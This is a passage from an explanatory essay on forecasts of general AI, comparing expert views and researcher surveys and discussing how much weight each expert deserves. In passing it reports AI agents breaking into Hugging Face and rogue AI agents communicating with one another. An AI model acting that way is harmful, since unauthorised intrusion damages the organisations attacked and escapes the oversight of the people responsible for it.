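Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* agrees that adoption is hard but expects it to go faster. Personal computers took about 20 years to spread to most jobs after they became invaluable, and AI has so far spread faster in nearly every way. The blog gives a 50% chance that AI able to do 90% of office-type jobs will exist by 2034, and a 50% chance that it will be doing half of that work within ten years of becoming able to. Someone with those estimates could expect AGI in 2034 and a fairly ordinary job market for several years afterwards.

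The "normal technology" view does not fit two cases well. AI companies adopt their own tools immediately, so slow adoption elsewhere would not delay automated AI research, although the need for experiments might. Slow adoption protects people from bad decisions about where to use AI, but it does not protect them from AI systems that break in, such as the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which the company had not adopted.

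### Why Stuart Russell does not rely on a date

Russell shares some of the sceptics' doubts about the current route to more capable AI, and Hinton's worries about controlling it. In March 2025 he told New Scientist that the benefits of conventional scaling had levelled off, and in 2026 he said AI systems were better mathematicians than all mathematics professors. These statements are compatible because much of the progress between them came from new kinds of training.

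Russell's case for acting early does not depend on when superintelligence arrives. In 2015 Ng compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that a better comparison would be a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without working out what people would breathe there. He argues that companies trying to build superintelligence should know how to control it before they succeed.

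The best objection comes from Amodei, who argues that early safety work may achieve little. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to show the dangerous behaviour researchers needed to study. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But Russell's proposal to make machines uncertain about what people want came from theory, not from experiments on powerful models, so at least some safety work could start early.

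### Who has moved since the autumn

Legg raised his estimate for minimal AGI from 50% to 65% in late November 2026, amid a run of results that included the Riemann proof, according to Inc. Russia. This is a moderate change, which would be justified by evidence about twice as likely to appear if minimal AGI will arrive in time as if it won't.

Christiano moved further. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him naming two "large updates" from the previous two months: AI's performance on research tasks in mathematics and computer science, and data from Anthropic and METR suggesting that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also shortened its timelines after the METR report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz welcomes these changes but thinks many people are only now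 accepting evidence they should have accepted months earlier. He also worries that some now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of one possibility.

Hassabis had already changed his position by October, before the Riemann proof. LeCun kept his, and two days after Alpöge released the proof he was still citing the lack of a level-5 self-driving car. Marcus's forecast dates from June and Vinyals's from May, so neither reflects a reaction to the proof.

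Christiano expects progress in mathematics to carry over to AI research, so for him the Riemann proof was evidence of what might come next. LeCun could explain the proof more easily because he had excluded mathematics from his criticism a month earlier. He would find it much harder to explain a robot that could learn an unfamiliar household job as quickly as a teenager.

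## What surveys of AI researchers show

Reporters tend to ask the same few dozen people for opinions on AI. Surveys can show how common each opinion is among the thousands of other researchers. But the results depend heavily on how the questions are worded and who replies, so a statement like "AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" can be accurate but misleading.

### The first polls

In 2006, at a Dartmouth College conference marking fifty years of AI research, the organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 50 chose "never" and 50 chose "more than 50 years". Müller and Bostrom (2016) published these results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, along with their own poll from 2012 and 2013. In their poll, they asked by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that can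 "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

Of the 549 people invited, 170 (31%) replied. The median year given for a 50% chance was 2040, so about half the respondents named an earlier year and half a later one. Only seven said the chance would never reach 50%.

The two questions differed, and 72 of the 170 replies came from people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, which probably attract few people who think it impossible. The results therefore don't show that researchers had given up on "never" within six years. The conference-goers' median was 2040, while the medians of the other three groups fell between 2048 and 2050. The groups differed more over what would follow. Assuming that such machines existed, the conference-goers gave a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years,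 compared with 50% among the most cited researchers in the field.

### Why two similar questions gave dates 69 years apart

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has put nearly identical questions to AI researchers four times since 2016. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe the third round. In autumn 2023 they wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at one of six leading venues the year before, and 2,778 people (15%) took part. Chance decided which of two questions about surpassing people each respondent saw:

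- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI): when will it be feasible for "unaided machines" to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers?
- Full automation of labour: when will it be feasible for machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers?

The question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) got 1,714 answers, and the one about full automation got 774. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116, 69 years later.

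This makes little sense if an occupation is a bundle of tasks. A machine that beats surgeons at every task in surgery beats them at surgery, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. The groups were chosen at random and should have held much the same opinions, so the difference in their answers must come mainly from the questions.

Grace and colleagues don't know what caused it, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people who got the other question had first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to go. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work may find it harder to believe that machines will soon do everything. (The most popular category for the last job was computing and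 mathematics, where AI has since advanced fastest.)

Respondents may also have thought about when employers would adopt the machines, although both questions told them to consider only what was feasible. Adoption and feasibility are easy to confuse. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes full automation as requiring "economic deployment", which the question had excluded. Language models drafted most of that review, so a person may not have made the mistake.

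Grace and colleagues also varied the form of the questions. Half the respondents named the years in which the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half gave the chance of HLMI within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. Although both groups came from the same population, the 50% date was 2040 (17 years away) with the first method and 2057 (34 years away) with the second. The published date of 2047 combines the two sets of answers.

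Most researchers probably work out a date only when asked, and the details of the question affect their answer. Neither 2047 nor 2116 is therefore a date to plan by. Changes between surveys with the same wording are more informative, and both dates have become earlier since 2022. The HLMI date barely changed between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, then fell to 2047 in 2023 and to 2042 in the latest round. The date for full automation fell from 2164 in 2022 to 2116 in 2023 and to 2098 in the latest round.

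### Surveys since 2024

AI Impacts published its latest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. The researchers answered in December 2024, before nearly all of today's reasoning models existed. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, got 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake.

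More recent answers come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025. Not all of its experts are AI researchers. The 277 who answered *Wave 2* (2025) were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. Superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and members of the public answer the same questions.

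LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can show whether individuals have changed their minds. The share of experts who thought AI would most likely rank by 2040 as a "technology of the century", like electricity, rose from 38% to 53% between the summer of 2025 and the following spring, although most people barely changed their views, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

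In the same wave, in April and May 2026, LEAP asked about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. If that happens, the median forecast for the date is 2050.

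The 2050 date assumes that AGI will happen at all. The panel put the chance of that at 80%, and the chance that it comes by 2050 if it does at 50%, which gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Interpolating between the panel's other dates, the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057. That is later than the 2042 in AI Impacts' survey, even though HLMI includes physical tasks and LEAP's AGI does not. The questions differ in other ways (LEAP requires that the system be on sale and that a panel agree it qualifies), but economists and policy researchers may also expect slower progress than people who publish on machine learning. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the next wave, which was about harms rather than dates.

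LEAP's practice of asking people to predict the panel's opinion has led to a reporting error before. In 2025 it described three scenarios for 2030 and asked what share of the panel would say each was closest to reality. The average expert's answer for the "rapid" scenario was 23%. The institute first presented this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, then corrected it after critics objected, as an update to *Introducing LEAP* explains. A share of the panel is not a probability, just as a candidate who is certain to get 23% of the vote does not have a 23% chance of winning. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* adds that even the slow scenario assumed faster progress on household robots than an optimistic Wall Street analyst expected. Sceptics may therefore have had no answer that fitted their views.

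The best-known figure on how AGI might be reached comes from a panel convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). In its 2025 survey, 76% of 475 respondents said that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, according to Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*. The respondents were judging a method, not a date, though people often cite the result as evidence that AGI is far off. Someone who expected a new method within three years could have answered "very unlikely" and still expected AGI by 2030. "Scaling current approaches" is also as hard to define as "language model", so two people who agree on the facts could disagree about whether today's systems fit the description.

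In the newest poll, conducted from 1 to 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report, gives the results. AGI meant a system at least as good as a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks unlike those in its training. Of the respondents, 22% said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. Only 4% thought it could not be built. Yet 52% said it would take a fundamental breakthrough, so some respondents must expect that breakthrough soon.

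Even if Cybernews had picked its 103 respondents at random, the usual margin of error would be about 8 points either way on the 22% and 10 points on the 52%, so the poll can't show whether most researchers think a breakthrough is needed. It suggests that a loose definition of AGI and two more years of progress bring the expected date much closer. All of these researchers answered before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

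| Survey | Answers from | Replies | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 170 (31%) | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 50% chance by 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | Every task; every occupation | 50% by 2047; 50% by 2116 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | 2,052 (10%) | The same two | 50% by 2042; 50% by 2098 |
| AAAI panel | Published 2025 | 475 | Will scaling current approaches yield AGI? | 76% say unlikely or very unlikely |
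| LEAP, eighth wave | April–May 2026 | Fixed panel | Non-physical work, at the 90th percentile | 80% before 2100; if so, 2050 |
| Cybernews | October 2026 | 103 | When will AGI arrive? | 66% say already here or within five years |

### What a median hides

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in August and September 2025, the median expert gave a 60% probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, each with a million-dollar prize.

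That sounds like a profession leaning gently towards yes. But a quarter of the experts said 81% or more and another quarter said 30% or less. At 81%, someone should accept odds of four to one on AI succeeding, while at 30% they should bet on failure at two to one. If all the experts had said 60%, the median would have been exactly the same. (AI took 14 months.)

Murphy and colleagues estimate that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Suppose a panel has two experts. One thinks AGI will arrive in either 2030 or 2040, with equal odds, and the other thinks 2040 or 2050, also with equal odds. Each expert's two dates are five years from that expert's average, which gives a variance (the average squared distance from the average) of 25. The experts' averages, 2035 and 2045, are each five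 years from the panel's average of 2040, which adds another 25, or half the total. Reporting only "2040" would leave out both the experts' own uncertainty and their disagreement.

Researchers may not realise how much they disagree with one another. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of their respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

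A median can also jump when opinion has hardly changed. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. In December 2024 the median had doubled to 10%, but the mean had risen only to 18.3%. People like round numbers, so many answer exactly 5% or 10%, and a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other. Across all versions of the 2024 question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. If slightly fewer had done so, the median would have been lower.

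The wording of a question affects researchers' answers about risks as much as their answers about dates. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for a study published in 2025. Portfolio reports that when such a survey asked an open question about researchers' main concern, only 3% named existential risk. This is compatible with AI Impacts' result, because a researcher who gives a 10% chance of disaster this century may still worry more about the fake videos already in circulation. In AI Impacts' survey, 83% of respondents considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern.

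At the other extreme, a panel of 272 experts convened by MIT judged 18 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). The panel counted losses of more than 100 billion US dollars as a catastrophe, so a sufficiently costly wave of cybercrime would qualify even though it wouldn't threaten humanity's survival.

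### Who replies, and who gets asked

If only 10% of researchers reply to a survey, it doesn't show what the other 90% think. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* warned that the 2023 survey may have been biased towards alarm. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suggested that this could happen if researchers who aren't worried about AI didn't bother to open the survey.

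Grace answers in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so few people could have known it would ask about extinction. Her team also paid respondents and sent many reminders. Of those who answered any question, 95% reached the end, so few people quit over the questions about extinction. The best evidence is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of machines smarter than people also gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or a similar outcome. They had no obvious reason to seek out such a survey.

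Some bias surely remains, but it would have to be large to change the overall findings. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, the 51% in the 2024 survey would correspond to a true figure of 34%, still about a third of the field. Some biases also work in the opposite direction. In 2023, researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to reply, but those who did expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents, so a representative sample would have given a somewhat earlier date.

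A higher response rate would still help. The study by O'Donovan and colleagues had more respondents than any of Grace's, but its response rate was 4%. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had ignored their poll to find out what they had missed, but got three more answers, too few to show anything. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused, telling them that "even just formulating such a questionnaire is biased". His refusal was more informative, because people who reject a question altogether rarely show up in its results.

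Whom a survey invites can matter more than who replies. AI Impacts invites people who publish at academic venues, where the leading AI companies now publish less, so its surveys probably underrepresent the people who see the newest systems first. Those people may expect faster progress. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. Company staff have better information but also a financial interest in rapid progress, so including more of them would not necessarily make a survey more accurate.

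People who choose to attend an event about AI risk are a much worse guide. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers an audience at Harvard gave to nearly the same extinction question before the event. The median was about 50%, ten times the researchers' figure.

### Two camps, and what a correlation can show

Most surveys record what researchers think but not why. Severin Field looked for the reasons in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts on arguments for and against taking the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously ("P(doom)" is a nickname for the probability of one). The experts' answers put them in two groups. One saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that they may not be able to control. The split resembles the one between LeCun and the other two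 winners. Even so, 78% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Many of the researchers surveyed did not know the basic ideas of the AI safety debate, and only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. Those least familiar with such ideas were also the least worried.

Some sceptics might worry if they did the reading, but the correlation doesn't show that they would. It would look the same if the worry came first and led people to read about safety, or if a third factor, such as working among people who talk about the subject, produced both. Even if learning the arguments does make people worry, the arguments could still be wrong. Similarly, people who know what a "rising sign" is are more likely to believe in astrology, but that isn't evidence that astrology is true.

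A researcher could separate these explanations by giving the arguments to a random half of a group of sceptics and comparing the two halves afterwards. The 2023 survey gives a reason to doubt that familiarity is the main cause of concern. If it were, people who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines should have given a lower risk than everyone else, but their median was the same. LeCun is also a clear exception, since he debated instrumental convergence with Stuart Russell in 2019 and remained unconvinced.

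Field's result is more useful for judging how much a sceptical majority would prove. Such a majority would be evidence against the case for danger if most of the sceptics had studied it and found a flaw, but much weaker evidence if most have never come across one of its central premises. Likewise, the number of worried researchers is much weaker evidence for the case if they have never read a good reply to it.

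### Where the three winners would fall

Hinton expects machines to be more intelligent than people between about 2029 and 2036. In AI Impacts' latest survey, the chance of HLMI doesn't reach 50% until 2042, and the median expert on LEAP gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Hinton's forecast is well towards the early end, but the gap is smaller than it seems, because being more intelligent than people is a lower bar than doing every task better and more cheaply, as HLMI requires. He would look slightly cautious among the Cybernews respondents, two-thirds of whom said that AGI existed or was at most five years away.

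Hinton's estimate of the risk, 10% to 20%, is close to the middle of the 2024 survey, as both the median and the mean fall within that range. He is somewhat more pessimistic than this suggests, because the survey's question, unlike his estimate, had no time limit and included outcomes short of extinction. Still, about a quarter of the researchers gave 25% or more.

Bengio is harder to place because he gives no date, and even someone who shared the LEAP median could accept his advice to plan for human-level AI within a decade. He would clearly belong to the 72% in AI Impacts' survey who want more research on AI safety. On speed, 34% of the survey's respondents would be most optimistic about the next five years if AI progressed faster, and 34% if it progressed more slowly. Opinion may have shifted since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle,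 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a later poll, apparently the one by Cybernews, want to slow or stop work on the most advanced systems.

LeCun would have agreed with the 76% in the AAAI survey. Hinton and Bengio perhaps would have too, since all three wrote in 2021 that scaling alone would not be enough. LeCun's timeline is not unusual either. He allows five to ten years for a new paradigm and more time after that, which could easily end before LEAP's 2050. He stands apart on danger. Half of the researchers surveyed in 2023 put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5% or more, while LeCun says he has "zero concerns".

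## Which experts deserve weight, and how their predictions have fared

Surveys show that LeCun holds a minority view about danger, but minorities are sometimes right. An outsider who can't check the technical claims needs other grounds for trusting one expert over another. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use when experts contradict each other:

- the arguments they give, and how well they answer their opponents
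- how many other experts agree with them
- their credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

Goldman, a philosopher, thinks track records may be the most useful of these. A layperson can look for any of them without becoming an expert, but each can mislead.

### Judging arguments without being able to check them

Goldman calls a statement "esoteric" if only specialists can check it and "exoteric" if anyone can. LeCun's remark that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours is exoteric. His claim that machines learn more by predicting abstract representations than by predicting pixels is esoteric. In Hinton's case, anyone can see that people can copy a program but not a brain, but few can judge whether the brain's way of learning is inferior. Bengio's argument that no known barrier remains is hard to check for a different reason. A layperson can't tell whether there is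 no known barrier or they just haven't heard of it.

When laypeople cannot judge the decisive step in an argument themselves, they can still watch how the experts respond to each other. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, Goldman takes this as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that the first knows more. He puts much less trust in quick, polished replies, which may only show that someone is good at debating.

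None of the three winners has a clearly stronger case than the others. LeCun wants guardrails against harmful plans but hasn't shown how a machine would recognise all of them. Hinton hasn't explained how to give a machine a mother's concern for people, and Bengio's predictor would be safe only if nobody used it to run an agent. In October 2026, LeCun exempted mathematics and software from his criticism of language models. He deserves credit for narrowing the claim, but his critics had been right about those two subjects.

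Most people come across these arguments in short interviews, where an expert may have only one sentence to answer an objection. If a reply seems to be missing, it may be in a technical paper that newspaper readers never see.

### What a second opinion adds

Of the three winners, Hinton and Bengio agree about the danger and LeCun disagrees. But counting the experts on each side can mislead. To explain why, Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion, even if the guru is usually right.

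Suppose an expert accepts 80% of the true claims in her field and 40% of the false ones. Her agreement is then twice as likely if a claim is true as if it is false, so someone who started at 50% should move to 67%. If an equally reliable expert reaches the same conclusion independently, the probability rises to 80%. If the other expert only repeats what she said, it stays at 67%. For a second expert Y to add anything to the opinion of X about a hypothesis H, Goldman shows that this must be true:

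P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

Y must be less likely to agree with X when X is wrong than when X is right. Y can meet this condition by working separately, or by testing X's reasons before agreeing.

Hinton and Bengio are old colleagues who changed their minds within months of each other, after the same product came out. In May 2023 Bengio described himself as "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns, Fortune reported. But he had reached that position by a different argument, and he called Hinton "kind of a pessimistic person" and himself more of an optimist. Their agreement therefore counts for more than one opinion but less than two independent ones. Employees of one AI company also influence one another, since they see the same unreleased models and talk every day, so agreement among a hundred of them is much weaker evidence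 than agreement among a hundred independent experts.

Which experts are in the majority also depends on the question. Semafor's *AI ‘godfather’ LeCun slights Meta’s superintelligence chief Wang* (January 2026) described one of LeCun's best-known opinions, that scaling up language models will not produce superintelligence, as "more or less consensus". Someone who simply followed the majority would agree with LeCun about scaling but disagree with him about danger.

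### What a Turing Award certifies

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, since experts award them to people they vouch for. The Turing Award shows that leading computer scientists admire Hinton, Bengio and LeCun's work on neural networks. All three have it, so it isn't a reason to trust one over another. It is also weak evidence of their skill at forecasting, economics or keeping machines under control.

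In their 2007 book *Rethinking Expertise*, the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish "contributory" expertise, which is needed to do a specialist's work, from "interactional" expertise, which is enough to discuss it competently. Collins had spent decades among physicists who search for gravitational waves. When he and one of those physicists answered the same technical questions in writing, most of the specialists who read the answers could not tell which were Collins's.

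The three winners have contributory expertise in designing neural networks. The four questions call for other kinds too:

| Question | Other expertise that would help |
|---|---|
| Possibility | Neuroscience and the philosophy of mind |
| Timing | Forecasting, and the economics of chips, energy and investment |
| Route | Recent experience of training the largest models |
| Control | Computer security, law and the behaviour of institutions |

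None of the three leads a team that trains the largest language models, so even on the route to AI more capable than people, they rely partly on what others tell them. Bengio works on control more than the other two and probably knows the proposals best, but nobody has experience controlling such AI.

Forecasting is a skill of its own. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters could tell what would happen from what wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* cites evidence that experts' judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgments, and that experts have much the same biases.

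Knowledge of AI can help in predicting its progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters underestimated progress more than AI experts did. Skill at forecasting politics may not carry over to a technology that improves this quickly.

How much people doubt a technology can also depend on how close they are to it. In *Inventing Accuracy*, a 1990 study of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie described a "certainty trough". The engineers who built the guidance systems knew the systems' weaknesses and were unsure how accurate the missiles would be. Supporters of a rival weapon, the bomber, also doubted the missiles. The people with the fewest doubts were those in between, who relied on the missiles but hadn't built them.

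LeCun resembles the supporters of the bomber because he doubts language models and is committed to a rival design. His commitment may help explain his doubts, but it doesn't show that they are mistaken. Hinton and Bengio now follow the largest models from outside, which puts them nearer the middle, where MacKenzie would expect people to overrate what a technology can do.

The staff of AI companies don't fit the pattern. They are the closest to the technology, yet Field, Douglas and Krueger found in interviews that they were less sceptical of explosive growth than academics were. MacKenzie's engineers were judging whether a finished system worked as well as its users believed, whereas AI developers are judging how good the next system will be, and may have already seen it.

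### Money and motives

Goldman illustrates the effect of financial interests with a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports sponsored by nonprofits, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies may pay to study the drugs they already expect to do well. But the gap is large enough that readers should give a company's good news less weight than its bad news.

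All three winners have had something to gain or lose. Hinton worked for Google for a decade, which gave him an obvious reason to play down the dangers until he left. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, complained that he hadn't spoken out while he had influence there. Hinton had also invested in Cohere, an AI company whose head, Aidan Gomez, dismissed talk of extinction as "detached from the reality" of what the models could do. Hinton's warnings might therefore have cost him money, although they have also made him much more famous.

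Fortune notes that Bengio is the only one of the three who never took a job with a technology giant. But his nonprofit, LawZero, depends on governments and donors who believe that AI is dangerous. LeCun's former employer, Meta, had reason to oppose strict rules on AI, and the investors in his startup, AMI Labs, are betting that the field needs world models.

It is useful to check whether an expert's opinion came before their financial interest in it. According to Semafor, LeCun was already criticising language models at the start of the ChatGPT era, while his employer was investing heavily in them. Bengio changed his mind in 2023 and founded LawZero two years later. Both men founded organisations because of opinions they already held, but an organisation can make it harder for its founder to change his mind again. If LeCun decided that language models were enough after all, he would have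 to explain this to his investors, and Bengio would face a similar problem if he stopped worrying about AI.

Goldman also warns about biases that a whole field shares, which nobody can detect by comparing its members. AI researchers of every opinion gain money and attention when the public believes that AI will change the world.

LeCun often argues by questioning other people's motives. In October 2026 he said that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push" and called Anthropic's Dario Amodei "deluded" (Constantin, 2026, *'I think he's completely deluded'*). On 22 November, according to NDTV, he wrote that Amodei had always been "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal" and so that Amodei would stay in control. Open models are those that anyone can download and run. LeCun was in effect accusing Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, in which companies use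 regulation to protect themselves from competitors.

These two accusations don't fit together well. A deluded person believes in the danger, while someone who hypes it for gain knows that it is smaller than he claims. (People can, of course, fear something sincerely and still exaggerate it.)

Amodei had already denied the central claim in July, saying that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called such models a public good if they lack dangerous capabilities, but argued that people could use more powerful ones for cyberattacks and biological attacks. In 2023 he had told a US Senate subcommittee that a company can monitor and restrict a model it runs itself, but not one it has released. His denial doesn't fully answer LeCun, because rules short of a ban could still hurt Anthropic's competitors.

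Even if LeCun is right about Amodei's motives, that only means people shouldn't simply take Amodei's word, not that his argument is wrong. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, nobody can recall it, no matter who profits from saying so. Motives matter most when listeners have to rely on the speaker, such as when Amodei describes unreleased models that outsiders can't examine.

Suspicion about motives should also apply evenly. LeCun points out that a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with ties to the AI safety movement, is married to Anthropic's president. Open Philanthropy also helped to fund the LEAP panel. Yet Murphy and colleagues report that the panel's median expert expected much slower progress than the heads of the AI companies did, which is not the result a funder seeking alarming forecasts would want.

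### Predictions from famous researchers

Track records are useful because laypeople can eventually check predictions that only experts could have made. Goldman's example is a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only someone with special knowledge can predict it now, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to see whether it happens. If a person keeps getting such predictions right, a layperson can infer that the person knows something, without understanding how they know it.

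Nobody has a track record on AGI itself. Sarma and colleagues note that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check calibration, or whether things a forecaster calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Outsiders have to judge experts by their predictions about smaller matters.

Early predictions were far too optimistic, including those of Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, who both won the Turing Award. In 1958 Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the champion in a match until 1997. Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 1967 Minsky expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be substantially solved within a generation. *Life* magazine quoted him in 1970 as saying it would take three to eight years, although he later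 disputed the quotation.

Hinton's best-known failed prediction came in 2016, when he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists the prediction as missed. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

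Hinton may still be right about the images, but radiologists also advise other doctors, talk to patients and carry out procedures. He knew how well networks could learn to read a scan, but to predict what would happen to radiologists he also needed to know how hospitals work.

LeCun has erred in the opposite direction. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, he said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because he believed that no text explains this. In 2023, GPT-4 could answer questions of this kind. LeCun could reply that it had learned to talk about tables without understanding them, but then no chatbot's answer could have proved him wrong.

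His forecasts that language models will reach their limits are still open, though the one for early 2027 looks unlikely to come true. His doubts about robots and self-driving cars have held up much better.

Bengio has made fewer wrong predictions, partly because he makes fewer testable ones. In May 2023 he worried that people would use chatbots for cyberattacks and disinformation, but he gave no date or probability. Judging experts only by their mistakes would reward vagueness. When Bengio did extrapolate a trend, on the London panel, progress soon exceeded his projection.

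Jensen Huang dismissed Hinton's estimate of the risk of extinction and said in the same interview, "All of his predictions have been wrong." According to Constantin, Hinton replied that people had dismissed as science fiction the idea of rogue AI agents that talk to one another, but "it's all happened." This counts against anyone who had ruled such agents out, but a general warning is too vague to score as a forecast. Hinton's estimate of the risk can't be called wrong yet, because something with a 10% or 20% chance usually doesn't happen.

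Even so, Huang's claim is false. Hinton kept working on neural networks when most of the field had given up on them, and he turned out to be right. But Bengio and LeCun did the same, so this is no reason to trust Hinton over them. Nor does it show that he will be right the next time he disagrees with the majority. Many scientists in the 1990s stuck to unpopular ideas that turned out to be wrong, and few people remember those scientists.

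### Did nearly everyone expect too little?

By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five predictions, and only one had come true, that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The failures included Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. This record may make forecasters look more reckless than they are, because the site deliberately collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, and those with the shortest deadlines, which are often the boldest, tend to be settled first.

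Todd looked at a wider range of forecasts and found the opposite. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, and AI experts had underestimated it too. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Someone who assumed that whatever they promised in six months would take between six and 18 would have done well. Some of the forecasts, including one from LEAP's experts, compare with events like this:

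| Who | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a major open problem in mathematics around 2054 | 2026 |
| LEAP's median expert, 2025 | 75% on FrontierMath by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, August 2025 | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

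An earlier test gave a similar result. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts predicted progress in AI, among other things. The institute scored the predictions in September 2025 and found that both groups had underestimated progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, according to its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Their forecasts were even less accurate for the Olympiad gold medal that AI won in 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

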